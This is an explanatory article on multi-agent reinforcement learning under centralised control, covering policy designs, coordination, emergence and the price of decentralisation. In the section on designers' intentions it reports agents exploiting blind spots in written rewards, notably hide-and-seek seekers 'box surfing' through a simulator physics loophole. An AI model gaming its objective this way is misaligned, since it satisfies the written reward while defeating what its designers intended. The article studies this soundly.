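# Emergent coordination strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning with centralised control

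## One policy for a whole team, and what counts as an emergent strategy

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as units in a strategy game, players in simulated soccer or robots in a warehouse, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Under centralised control, one learned rule selects the actions of a whole team, much as one player commands an army in StarCraft. A team trained this way can develop tactics that nobody programmed, such as concentrating its attacks on the enemy unit that keeps the others alive. Researchers call such tactics emergent, though the term fits centralised control less well than one might expect.

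### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, a learner receives a *state*, which describes the situation, at each time step and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state onward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

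Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what action $a$ is worth in state $s$. After each step, which brings reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it blends the old estimate with a fresh one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the fresh one counts:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big)$$

Here $b$ ranges over the actions available to the learner in the new state. The update uses the estimate for that state, so credit passes back to earlier states and actions. If only scoring is rewarded, the position just before a goal gains value first, then the pass that led to it, then the run that opened up the pass. The learner needs no separate reward for the run, but it must have tried it now and then.

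### A team as a single learner

The usual model of a cooperating team is the multi-agent Markov decision process, or MMDP, which Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, put forward in 1996 while asking how far single-agent methods carry over to teams. In the notation of a textbook, Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it is the tuple

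$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, H, \gamma \rangle$$

$I$ is the set of $n$ agents and $S$ is the set of states. Each agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$, and a *joint action* $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists every agent's action at one time step. $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that the joint action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Every agent receives the same reward, so none can raise its own reward by lowering the team's, and a unit that sacrifices itself for a win receives the same reward as the survivors.

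The tuple has no separate element for opponents, so in a two-sided game they count as part of the environment. Creus Castanyer (2023) points out in *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* that $T$ changes during training if the opponent is also learning.

A single policy can control the whole team by mapping each state to a joint action, $\pi: S \to A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$. This turns the team problem into a single-agent problem in which every action is a list. Q-learning still applies, with $\mathbf{a}$ replacing $a$ in the update above, and other single-agent algorithms transfer in the same way. Using one policy also avoids a problem that arises when agents learn separately, which is that each agent faces teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent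 Reinforcement Learning* that separate learning loses its theoretical guarantees of convergence for this reason.

The number of joint actions a central controller must choose from grows quickly with team size. Balachandar, Dieter and Ramachandran (2019), in *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to play soccer on a grid of 10 by 18 squares. A player can stay put, step to one of eight neighbouring squares or pass to a teammate. With three players a side, each player has 11 actions and the team has $11^3 = 1{,}331$ joint actions, which is manageable. With eleven a side, each player would have 19 actions and the team $19^{11}$, more than a hundred trillion. Large strategy games have even more. Balachandar and colleagues decided against a central controller for this reason, without training one.

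The tuple does not specify who chooses the actions, as Amato stresses. If every agent sees the full state, separate agents can play exactly as a central controller would. Each agent holds a copy of the finished central policy, looks up the joint action for the current state, and carries out its own part. This works as long as the policy is deterministic and all the agents see the same thing. It fails when they see different parts of the field, because a central controller can act on everyone's observations while each separate agent has only its own. Finding the best separate policies is then harder in theory, even though each agent has fewer actions to choose from. In the worst case, it takes essentially doubly exponential time, compared with essentially exponential time for finding the best policy for one controller with partial information.

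### Three arrangements of control

Suppose an opponent in grid soccer is carrying the ball towards goal and two defenders are equally close to him. One defender should tackle and the other should cover the goal, but it does not matter which does which.

A *central controller* is one network that takes in the whole team's information and returns all the players' actions together. For example, it can choose "left tackles, right covers" or the reverse as one joint action. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a single agent that holds all the information both in training and in use.

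A *shared network* is also a single network, but it runs once per player, on that player's own observation, and each run returns one action. In the grid soccer experiments, the observation was a picture of the pitch with the player's own position marked on a separate layer. Each defender's observation therefore included everything on the pitch, but not its teammate's choice of action at that moment. If the two observations are mirror images, the network may well return mirror-image actions, so that both defenders tackle. Terry and colleagues analyse a common remedy, which is to label each observation with the player's identity. They prove that a single network can then represent the best policy for every player, even where those policies differ. The defenders can therefore learn that the left one always tackles, but this convention is fixed in training rather than chosen during play.

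With *separate policies*, each player has its own network and acts only on its own observation. Players can specialise, one as a striker and one as a defender, but none learns from the others' experience unless the training procedure arranges it, as it often does. *Centralised training with decentralised execution*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach for cooperative teams, uses another network, the critic, to evaluate the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ given the full state. The critic is discarded after training, and each agent draws its action from $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. A shared network can be trained the same way, so the number of sets of weights a team has does not determine what information each agent's choice can depend on.

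Published work often uses "centralised" for both a central controller and a shared network. Terry and colleagues call a "hive-mind" controller the centralised case and, a paragraph later, call full parameter sharing the most extreme case of centralised learning. For Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, "centralized" training means that all agents share one network, through which each passes its own observation. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) likewise lists parameter sharing in the popular software libraries RLlib and EPyMARL as a centralised approach. The term "hive" is also ambiguous, since *Learning to crawl* (2025) uses it for agents that all learn the same policy.

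Papers also often mislabel central control as decentralised execution when they classify the Multi-Agent Transformer, a network that chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking the earlier choices into account. Amato objects that it cannot run in a decentralised way, because each action depends on what the other agents see and on what some of them have already chosen. His reasoning works as a general test: control is central if an agent's action can depend, when it acts, on its teammates' observations and choices. By that test, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, AlphaStar, is a central controller. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on the same game, does not test central control.

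### Emergence under a central controller

Some definitions of emergence would exclude centrally controlled systems. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) surveyed the literature in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* and concluded that a system shows emergence when coherent patterns in the whole, such as a flock of birds, arise from interactions between the parts and are novel with respect to those parts. They list decentralised control among the characteristics of emergence because a central part could steer the whole only if it held a representation of the global behaviour, such as a plan, and the behaviour would then no longer be new relative to the parts.

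More recent safety work keeps the link. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, locate emergent effects in systems whose agents act separately on local information. They call a property emergent when checking the joint policy $\pi$ against a specification $F$ gives a different verdict from checking the agents one at a time:

$$F(\pi) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_n)$$

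A central controller has no separate $\pi_i$ to put into the right-hand side. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), a security document, also places emergence in the interactions between agents, but it adds that the behaviour is not programmed in any single agent, a condition that is easier to apply to centralised control.

For a centrally controlled team, it is useful to define an *emergent strategy* by its origin, as a recurring pattern of team behaviour that nobody programmed and that no term of the reward function directly rewards. A trained network may well contain something like a plan for the team, but no person put it there. The objection that central direction rules out emergence has some force, since units under a central controller are more like puppets than like birds in a flock. But that objection concerns where a pattern resides while the system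 runs, whereas a learned tactic is interesting because of how it arose.

The best-known illustration is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them; seekers received the opposite. The reward did not depend on how agents used the boxes and ramps in the play area. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Some 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and after another 10 million, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the area beforehand. These uses of boxes and ramps meet the definition of an emergent strategy, but staying inside the play area does not, because agents lost 10 points for straying too far.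 The agents shared a network, but each acted on its own observation, so the result is evidence about emergence and only indirectly about central controllers.

Grid soccer has harder cases. Stealing the ball earned a player 10 points, so a team that steals often has learned what it was directly rewarded for. If one player learned to draw an opponent into a spot where another could steal, that would count as emergent. Passing is harder to classify, because a successful pass scored −1 and a legal move scored −2, which favours passing without ever giving it a positive reward. How directly a behaviour is rewarded is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim of emergence means little without the list of reward terms. The strategy must also be recurring, since many odd things will happen once over a hundred million episodes.

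### What the designers intended

An emergent strategy need not be an unwelcome one. If people could fully specify the ideal behaviour, Altmann and colleagues argue, they could run the specification as a program and skip the learning. They use learning to get solutions they did not foresee, and the same freedom lets a learner exploit the blind spots in what they wrote down. Surprise alone, then, cannot separate a good tactic from a bad one. One has to compare the tactic with the designers' intentions, and that phrase covers at least three things:

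- the *reward as written*, meaning the numbers the code actually pays out;
- the *rules as meant*, meaning how the designers took the game or simulator to work, including whatever they never thought to forbid;
- the *purpose* the system serves, such as winning matches or moving goods around a warehouse without collisions.

The reward can easily differ from what the designer wants. In the strategy game Lux AI, Creus Castanyer rewarded his agent for producing water because wins were too rare a signal to learn from, although the player who has grown more lichen wins the game. Gross and colleagues warn of unsafe behaviour, such as collisions between agents, that violates requirements people assumed but left out of the reward.

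In hide-and-seek, the three senses lead to different conclusions. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned box surfing: they climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. Box surfing satisfied the reward as written, since the seekers saw the hiders. It didn't fit the rules as meant, since nobody picturing hide-and-seek imagines a player towing the box he stands on. Baker and colleagues had thought ramp locking was the last stage, and they report being surprised. But box surfing was a success for their purpose, which was to find out whether competition keeps producing new skills, and they count it among their six stages, whereas someone training real warehouse robots in the same simulator would have discarded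 the policy.

Central control narrows one of these gaps. Altmann and colleagues trace unwanted emergence to the step where designers split a goal for the whole system into separate goals for each agent, losing part of the original goal. A central controller trained on a single team reward skips that step. Designers still have to substitute a specification they can write down for the system they want, an earlier step that Altmann and colleagues discuss only in a footnote.

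### Is it there, is it coordination, is it wanted?

Striking behaviour in a trained team raises three questions. The first is whether it is a tactic at all, meaning a pattern that occurs more often than chance and the layout of the game would produce. The second is whether the agents are coordinating, so that their choices fit one another, or whether each would have done the same thing alone. The third is whether the reward favours the behaviour, the rules allow it, or it serves the purpose of the task.

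A statistical pattern in the agents' behaviour does not establish that they are coordinating. Three soccer players closing in on the ball carrier form such a pattern, but they would also do so if each ran the same network, trained to chase the ball, and took no account of the others. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices among the agents rather than from an agent's inability to act well by itself, but they concede that a low score is not enough to tell which occurred. A high score is likewise not enough to tell coordination from individual skill. Centralised control does not settle the question either, because a controller that selects every agent's action at once may still have learned a policy in which each agent acts without regard to the others.

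## Choosing how the policy selects every agent's action

A central controller with 10 units, each with 8 possible actions, chooses among $8^{10}$ (about 1.07 billion) joint actions at every time step. A network with a separate set of outputs for each unit needs only $10 \times 8 = 80$ outputs. Practical designs keep the number of outputs close to 80, but they make different trade-offs to do so. The design influences which tactics emerge because it affects which combinations of actions a team can produce reliably and which it is likely to find by chance during training.

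### From one long list to ten short ones

The most direct design takes in the state and outputs a separate value or probability for each of the 1.07 billion joint actions. It can represent any pattern of coordination, including a random mixture of patterns. But because each joint action is treated separately, what the policy learns about "units 1 to 9 attack while unit 10 retreats" does not carry over to the same attack with unit 10 standing still. The number of joint actions also changes whenever a unit dies. Han, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Grid-Wise Control for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Game AI*, consider the approach impractical as soon as a team grows even slightly.

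A *factorised* policy has one short list per unit and multiplies the probabilities:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

This can still be a central controller, since one network can read the whole team's information and produce all ten lists. Given the state, though, the policy draws each unit's action from its own list, independently of the others.

The simplest factorised network joins all the agents' observations into one long input. The network grows with the team, and it has to learn separately for each agent what the numbers mean, for example that the first two are a position. Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. A plain central network grew from about 10,900 parameters with four agents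 to 23,700 with eight.

Their alternative is *permutation equivariant*, which means that reordering the units in the input reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Each layer computes, for unit $i$ with input $x_i$,

$$f_i(x) = v(x_i) + \tanh\big(u(\bar{x})\big)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the units' inputs, and $v$ and $u$ are one-layer networks that all units share. The first term handles the unit's own situation. The second brings in the team's, and the tanh function keeps it within bounds so that it cannot swamp the first. On the same task this network went from about 11,700 parameters to 13,200, and it earned more reward than the plain one.

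The saving limits what the network can represent. Each agent gets information about its teammates only through averages, and Xu and colleagues concede that their network cannot approximate every permutation-equivariant function. A more basic limit applies to all permutation-equivariant networks, which must give two units with identical inputs identical outputs because swapping the units changes nothing. Like the two defenders in grid soccer, such units need a label or some other difference in their inputs before the network can give them different roles. Otherwise the team depends on their random draws happening to differ.

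### An action for every square of the map

Armies in strategy games constantly gain and lose units, which is difficult to handle with a network that has a fixed set of outputs. GridNet, proposed by Han and colleagues, addresses this by assigning actions to map cells. Its input is a map in which each cell holds the attributes of the unit there, or zeros if the cell is empty. A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the map, condenses this input into features and then expands them into a second map with a set of action probabilities in every cell. Each unit acts on the probabilities in its own cell, and the training procedure masks out the empty cells.

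GridNet is a central controller because one network takes the global map as input and selects an action for every unit. Its policy is also factorised, meaning that the probability of a joint action is the product of the action probabilities in the individual cells. Given the map, each unit's action is sampled independently of the others, so the units coordinate through what the network computes from the map.

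Because all cells share the same weights, a tactic that one unit discovers is immediately available to the others, and the policy does not depend on the size of the army. Han and colleagues trained the policy on battles between teams of five Immortals, a ranged unit in StarCraft II, and tested it with 10 and 20 units per side. It won every test game against two scripted opponents. With a mix of ranged and close-combat units, it still transferred well, winning 70% to 87% of games.

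The amount of computation GridNet needs depends on the size of the map and hardly at all on the number of units. Ten units with 8 actions each need 80 outputs, but on a 16 by 16 map GridNet computes $256 \times 8 = 2{,}048$. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) describes a small example from μRTS, a stripped-down strategy game for research, in which a player with two workers and a base on a 4 by 5 map gets 20 orders from GridNet and the game carries out three of them. On large maps, a unit's action may also not depend on teammates a moderate distance away, because a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring cells, unless the network shrinks the map between layers. Shrinking the map lets information travel further but blurs exact positions.

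The waste gets worse when each unit has many options. An order in μRTS has several parts, such as the type of action, a direction, what to build, and which nearby square to attack. Zwingenberger (2023), in *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments*, counts 526,848 combinations for a single unit. Following Huang and colleagues, he samples each part separately, which reduces the number of outputs to 78. This factorises the action within one unit, and it loses little because the game ignores parts that don't belong to the chosen type of action, such as a move direction when the unit is attacking. Even so, GridNet then has nearly 20,000 outputs on a 16 by 16 map.

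Zwingenberger removed the empty cells from the input. His network takes a list of the player's units, enemy units and resources on the map, each described by its position and attributes. A transformer processes each item using information from all the others and produces 78 outputs for each of the player's units. The policy is again central and factorised. It is also permutation equivariant, which is not a problem in μRTS because two units never occupy the same cell and so never have the same input.

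The meaning of the network's outputs can matter as much as their arrangement. In the Immortal battles, each unit had nine actions: moving in one of eight directions or attacking the nearest enemy. A team could therefore single out a particular opponent only by moving until that opponent was the nearest. This makes deliberate focus fire on a key opponent harder to learn, and harder for an observer to distinguish from units simply shooting at whatever is close. In μRTS, the order includes the square to attack, so a policy can pick its target directly.

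### One unit after another

The policy can also choose for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, instead of drawing each unit's action separately. Huang and colleagues compared GridNet with one such method, *unit action simulation*. At each time step, the policy picks a unit and an order for it. A copy of the game then computes the state in which the unit has received that order, and the policy picks the next unit and order from there. Once every unit has an order, the program discards the simulated states and sends all the orders to the real game together.

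The network is small because it handles one unit at a time and computes nothing for empty cells. But both the network and the simulation must run once per unit, so the method is faster than GridNet with few units and slower with many. It also needs a copy of the game's rules that a program can run. Zwingenberger adds that the game has to be close to deterministic, because with chance events each order could lead to several next situations, with no obvious one to continue from.

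In principle, later units can adapt to earlier ones because the simulated situation already contains the earlier orders, but how much they can adapt depends on what the observation includes. In Gym-μRTS, the map layers record whether a unit is moving, harvesting or attacking, but not whom it is attacking, and an attack takes several game frames to land. The second unit's input would therefore show that a teammate is attacking but omit the target, which the unit would need to know to focus fire. In the experiments, the two methods had similar win-loss records, though GridNet collected more of the intermediate rewards for harvesting and producing units.

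An *autoregressive* policy gets the same kind of dependence without a simulator, by feeding the earlier choices straight into the network:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

By the chain rule of probability, every distribution over joint actions can be written in this form, so the policy can represent any distribution the billion-entry list can while producing only 8 outputs at a time.

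The best-known example is the Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*. Its encoder reads all the agents' observations together. Its decoder then produces the actions one agent at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word.

They justify the design with a theorem about *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats the current policy's average in the same situation. For any order of the agents, the advantage of a joint action is a sum of individual steps:

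$$A(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^{m}(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}, a_m)$$

Here $\mathbf{o}$ is the list of all observations. The $m$-th term is the change in expected reward when agent $m$ commits to $a_m$, after agents 1 to $m-1$ have committed and while the later ones still act as usual. The terms add up exactly to the total change for the joint action because each is measured from where the previous one ended. If every agent in turn finds an action with a positive term, the joint action is better than average. For ten units with 8 actions each, this means searching 80 options instead of 1.07 billion.

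The 80 evaluations at a single moment guarantee only a joint action that is better than average, not the best of the billion possible ones. The first unit's term depends on what the later units currently tend to do, so a bold opening move looks bad if they have not yet learned to follow up on it. Repeated training can correct this, and Wen and colleagues use the theorem to guarantee steady improvement.

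The other drawbacks are slower play and dependence on the order of the agents. During play, choosing actions for ten units takes ten decoding steps in a row. Training avoids this delay because the recorded actions are already known, so the network can process all ten positions at once. The order matters because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, early agents influence later ones but not vice versa. The policy can represent any joint behaviour with any order, but some orders may make that behaviour harder to learn. Han and colleagues had already raised this objection to an older design that passed information along a chain of agents, where reordering the agents changed how well the trained policy played.

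### What separate draws lose

Suppose two units must attack the same one of two targets, and it doesn't matter which. If the first picks the left target with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, and the draws are independent, they match with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If two units choose independently between two targets, and one of them picks each target with equal probability, they match half the time whatever the other does. An autoregressive policy can instead pick the first unit's target at even odds and have the second unit copy it, so the team is unpredictable but always matches.

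A similar example comes from Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*. Exactly two of five units must fire. If each fires independently with probability $p$, the best choice is $p = 0.4$, and the team succeeds with probability

$$\binom{5}{2} (0.4)^2 (0.6)^3 = 0.3456$$

When exactly two of five units must fire, a policy that has each unit fire independently with probability 2/5 fails almost two times in three. An autoregressive policy chooses the units' actions one at a time, so it can set each unit's probability of firing to the number of shots still needed divided by the number of units still to choose. The first unit fires with probability 2/5. If it fires, the second fires with probability 1/4, and if it doesn't, with probability 2/4. Exactly two units always fire, and all ten pairs are equally likely.

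The 34.6% figure applies when all five units fire with the same probability. A factorised policy can succeed every time if units 1 and 2 always fire and the other three never do. It can also succeed every time in the matching game if both units always go left.

The same holds generally for a central controller that sees the full state and plays against a fixed opponent. Each state has at least one best joint action. A factorised policy can put all of unit 1's probability on the first entry of that joint action, all of unit 2's on the second, and so on. No random mixture can do better, because its expected reward is an average over joint actions and cannot exceed the reward of the best one. So if every unit's action depends on the same full state, and the network can give different units different outputs, a deterministic factorised policy can coordinate perfectly, although factorising has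 other drawbacks.

Against an opponent that adapts, two attackers may need to strike the same flank while keeping their choice of flank unpredictable. A factorised policy has to give up either the coordination or the unpredictability. A simple fix is to add a random number to the state and let every unit's action depend on it, so that the attackers' random choices match.

Exploration probably matters more for emergence. A team has to perform a tactic by accident before training can reinforce it. If five units each choose among five enemies uniformly at random, they all choose the same one once in 625 time steps on average. If the tactic is rewarded only after three such steps in a row, an attempt succeeds about once in 244 million. An untrained autoregressive policy does no better, because its later units have not learned to follow the earlier ones. Once they have, a random change in the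 first unit's choice can switch the whole team to a new target, so the team explores in coordinated moves. A factorised policy has to learn the tactic in smaller steps, which it can do if, for instance, two units attacking the same enemy already do slightly better than two attacking different enemies.

The last difficulty is choosing between equally good conventions. In the matching game, the effect on success of raising $p$ is $2q - 1$, which is zero when $q$ is one half. If both units start at even odds, the expected update is therefore zero, even though "always left" and "always right" would each succeed every time. In practice, noise in training tips the units towards one option, and the convention then reinforces itself. With more units and more options, the team may settle on a convention that works but is far from the best.

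### Settling on the wrong convention

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game for two agents and three actions. The team's reward is 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if their choices differ. A factorised policy can represent "both choose C", so the only question is whether training produces that policy.

Suppose each agent starts by choosing A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. A then gives an agent an average reward of $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 20 = -5$, compared with −14 for B and −12 for C. Each agent therefore does best by choosing A more often. Once both always choose A, neither gains by switching on its own. Matsunaga and colleagues find that the agents get stuck on A whether they update at the same time or take turns.

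The agent-chained method puts the agents in an order, as the Multi-Agent Transformer does, but gives each agent the probabilities with which earlier agents choose their actions, not the actions they draw. If all agents see the same state and hold copies of one another's policies, each can compute these probabilities itself. The agents therefore don't need to exchange messages, and execution stays decentralised.

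In the three-action game, both agents start training on A. Agent 2 learns to match agent 1 whenever agent 1 is certain to play A, B or C. Since agent 2 is no longer stuck on A, agent 1 compares payoffs of 5, 10 and 20 and switches to C. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that a tabular version of the method reaches the best joint policy from any starting point.

Despite the chain, this is not an autoregressive policy in the sense above. Agent 2 takes into account agent 1's action probabilities, which follow from the state, so the two agents' draws are still independent given the state. If agent 1 is equally likely to choose either of two targets, agent 2 receives only those odds, and the two will match half the time. The chain improves learning instead. When the researchers kept the extra inputs but removed the chained calculation of advantages from training, performance stayed close to that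 of MAPPO, a standard method without a chain.

The computation grows with the square of the number of agents. The tenth agent must first compute the action probabilities of the nine before it, and a team of ten needs 45 extra network runs in total at each time step. When agents see only part of the situation, they cannot calculate their predecessors' probabilities exactly, so each must train another network to estimate them from its own history.

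### Joint actions that independent choice cannot realise

Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that factorised policies, in which agents choose actions independently, cannot produce some kinds of coordinated behaviour, however they are trained. They propose Action-Graph Policies to overcome this limit.

This design represents every pair of an agent and one of its possible actions as a node in a graph, so ten agents with 8 actions each give 80 nodes. The nodes exchange information through several layers of attention, an operation that learns how much weight each node should give to every other. With 80 nodes, each layer takes up to 6,400 comparisons, and this number grows with the square of both the number of agents and the number of actions. Each agent then summarises its own nodes into a "coordination context". All agents choose at the same time, without waiting for one another,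 and each bases its choice on its own observation and context.

According to the theorem, some cooperative tasks have a best joint policy that no set of independent policies can carry out. The proof begins with the matching game, but independent agents can win that game by always choosing the same fixed action, so the proof adds a hidden state to create a gap. A coin that neither agent sees determines which target counts, and the team scores only if both agents choose that target. Independent agents then succeed at most half the time, and so does a central controller that can't see the coin. A policy given the result of the coin flip always succeeds. The gap therefore comes from missing information, and coordinating the agents' draws would not close it.

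A companion result compares probabilities instead of rewards. Exactly one of $N$ agents must act, and the target policy picks each agent with probability $1/N$. Agents that draw their actions independently cannot reproduce that distribution. This limitation matters wherever the even spread itself has value, as with an unpredictable attack. It does not reduce the reward in the task as stated, because a policy in which agent 1 always acts also scores every time.

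Choosing each agent's action by a separate score can also miss the best joint action. Suppose both agents playing 0 is worth 3, both playing 1 is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth −1. One can split these values into a score for each agent plus a correction for the pair, so that each agent's own score favours 1. Agents that follow their own scores then get 2, although the full set of values correctly marks 3 as the best. Independent agents could get 3 here too, by each playing 0, so the loss comes from choosing by the individual scores without the correction.

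The impossibility therefore holds only if all agents must use the same probabilities, the goal is an even spread over several joint actions, or the agents lack information that the ideal policy uses. None of these conditions applies to a central controller that reads the full state, can tell its agents apart and may act deterministically.

The last condition is common in practice, and it explains the paper's most striking experiment. Six agents each receive a private number between 0 and 1, and the two with the highest numbers must act while the other four hold back. If each agent acts whenever its own number exceeds a common cut-off, the team succeeds at most 32.9% of the time. Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 23% to 45% for the other methods that Gupta and colleagues tested. Each agent receives context built from all six agents' observations, so it can in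 effect check whether its number is among the top two. This moves the design a good way towards central control, by the test that Amato's objection to the Multi-Agent Transformer suggested, although Gupta and colleagues describe its execution as decentralised. When they cut the links between different agents' nodes, success fell to about the level of the independent methods.

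## Deciding whether central control is worth it

Anything a group of separate agents can do, a central controller can do as well. If each agent $i$ follows its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, a controller that receives all the observations can run those same policies side by side, and the team plays exactly as before. The controller can also do things the separate agents can't, such as sending unit 1 forward because of something only unit 2 has seen. Its best policy is therefore at least as good as theirs:

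$$J^*_{\text{central}} \ge J^*_{\text{separate}}$$

Here $J^*$ is the highest expected total reward that an arrangement allows. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulator of local energy markets, treats a single central policy as the theoretical upper bound on performance for this reason. The two sides are equal if every agent sees the whole state, because the team problem then reduces to a single-agent one (*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, 2026).

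The argument assumes that observations reach the controller, and orders reach the units, instantly and without loss. It also compares ideal policies, whereas anyone choosing between the two arrangements has only trained ones. Let $L$ be the amount by which a trained policy falls short of the best policy of its kind. The advantage of the trained central controller is then

$$J_{\text{central}} - J_{\text{separate}} = \big(J^*_{\text{central}} - J^*_{\text{separate}}\big) - \big(L_{\text{central}} - L_{\text{separate}}\big)$$

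The first bracket is never negative, but the second can be larger, and then the separate agents win.

### Why training may miss the best central policy

Much of the extra shortfall comes from the number of joint actions. Two agents with 5 actions each have 25 joint actions, and a central learner has to evaluate all 25, while an independent learner evaluates only its own 5. Random exploration covers the joint action space slowly, and Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, warn that it may be too inefficient for meaningful progress. In large StarCraft battles, they started the learner with a restricted set of actions and widened it in stages. Factorised and autoregressive policies need fewer outputs, but the team still has to find good combinations.

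A central controller also has more input to process, and must learn which units' observations matter for each unit's decision. Extra input can hurt performance even when each unit acts only on its own observations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?*, varied how far each unit could see in a StarCraft battle. QMIX, a standard method for training separate agents, did better with a sight range of 5 than with a range of 9, perhaps because it had less to generalise over.

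### Acting on joint actions the team has never tried

The clearest evidence on exploration comes from a game small enough to count every action. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) studies two predators hunting two prey on 5×5 and 8×8 grids. At each step, every animal moves in one of four directions or stays put, and a predator can catch prey alone. The learners store their values in tables rather than neural networks.

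Independent learners each keep a table over their own 5 actions. The central learner keeps one table per team over the 25 joint actions, and Atif and colleagues tried two ways of acting on it. In the *averaging* version, each predator averages the table over its partner's possible actions and independently picks its own best action. In the *joint* version, both predators carry out the best joint action in the table, which makes it a true central controller. Each version trained for 200,000 episodes with 10 random seeds per condition.

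On the small grid, with prey faster than the predators and no limit on stamina, the joint version made its two captures in 23.7 steps on average, compared with 40.8 for the averaging version. Acting on the best joint action therefore cut the average time by 42%, and it was faster in all 10 seeds. In the other small-grid settings, it helped little or not at all. On the 8×8 grid, the joint version was 6% to 15% slower than the averaging version in every setting and every seed. The averaging version is a fairly weak baseline, since it generally did worse than independent learners.

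Atif and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much of the table the team had filled in. All values start at zero, and a predator loses 5 points at every step, so actions the team has tried tend to have negative values. An untried action keeps its initial zero, which is higher than the values of most tried actions. On the small grid, in 14% to 27% of visits to a situation, the joint action with the highest value was one the team had never tried there. On the large grid, the figure was 80% to 94%, so choosing the best joint action mostly meant trying something new.

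The training budget made this almost inevitable. The small grid has about 280,000 states with 25 joint actions in each, so its table has 7 million entries. The large grid has 11.3 million states and about 280 million entries. Training lasted 200,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each, or at most 40 million steps in total. Even if the team never repeated a joint action in the same state, it could try only about one in seven of the large grid's entries.

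Atif and colleagues call this explanation plausible but say they did not test it directly. Part of the slowdown came instead from the joint version making its random exploratory moves as a team. When they switched those moves off, the joint version became somewhat faster than the averaging version on the large grid with faster prey.

They also found that a programming default could change which method won. The usual code for independent learners picks the first of any equally valued actions, while their central learner picked among them at random. With these defaults on the 8×8 grid, games between two independent teams ended sooner than games between two averaging teams in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, the averaging teams' games ended sooner in five of six. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, but a network can also choose joint actions it has rarely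 tried.

This task was a hard test for central control because it never required teamwork. *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (de Kock, Pretorius and Shock, 2025) used a game that does require it, in which any number of agents must settle on the same high-reward combination of actions. Fully centralised learning found the best solution and decentralised learning failed. Atif and colleagues add that in this comparison too, the central controller lost its advantage in larger settings.

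### The price of decentralisation

To measure what separate control costs, one needs to know the best possible result, and for most team problems nobody does. Bhustali and colleagues therefore built a maintenance problem small enough to solve almost exactly. Four components wear out, and each has an agent that can repair it, inspect it or do nothing, which gives 81 joint actions. The system works as long as at least $k$ of the four components work. With $k = 4$, every component is essential (a series system), and with $k = 1$, any one of them is enough (a parallel system). They define the price of decentralisation as the extra cost relative to the central optimum $C^*$:

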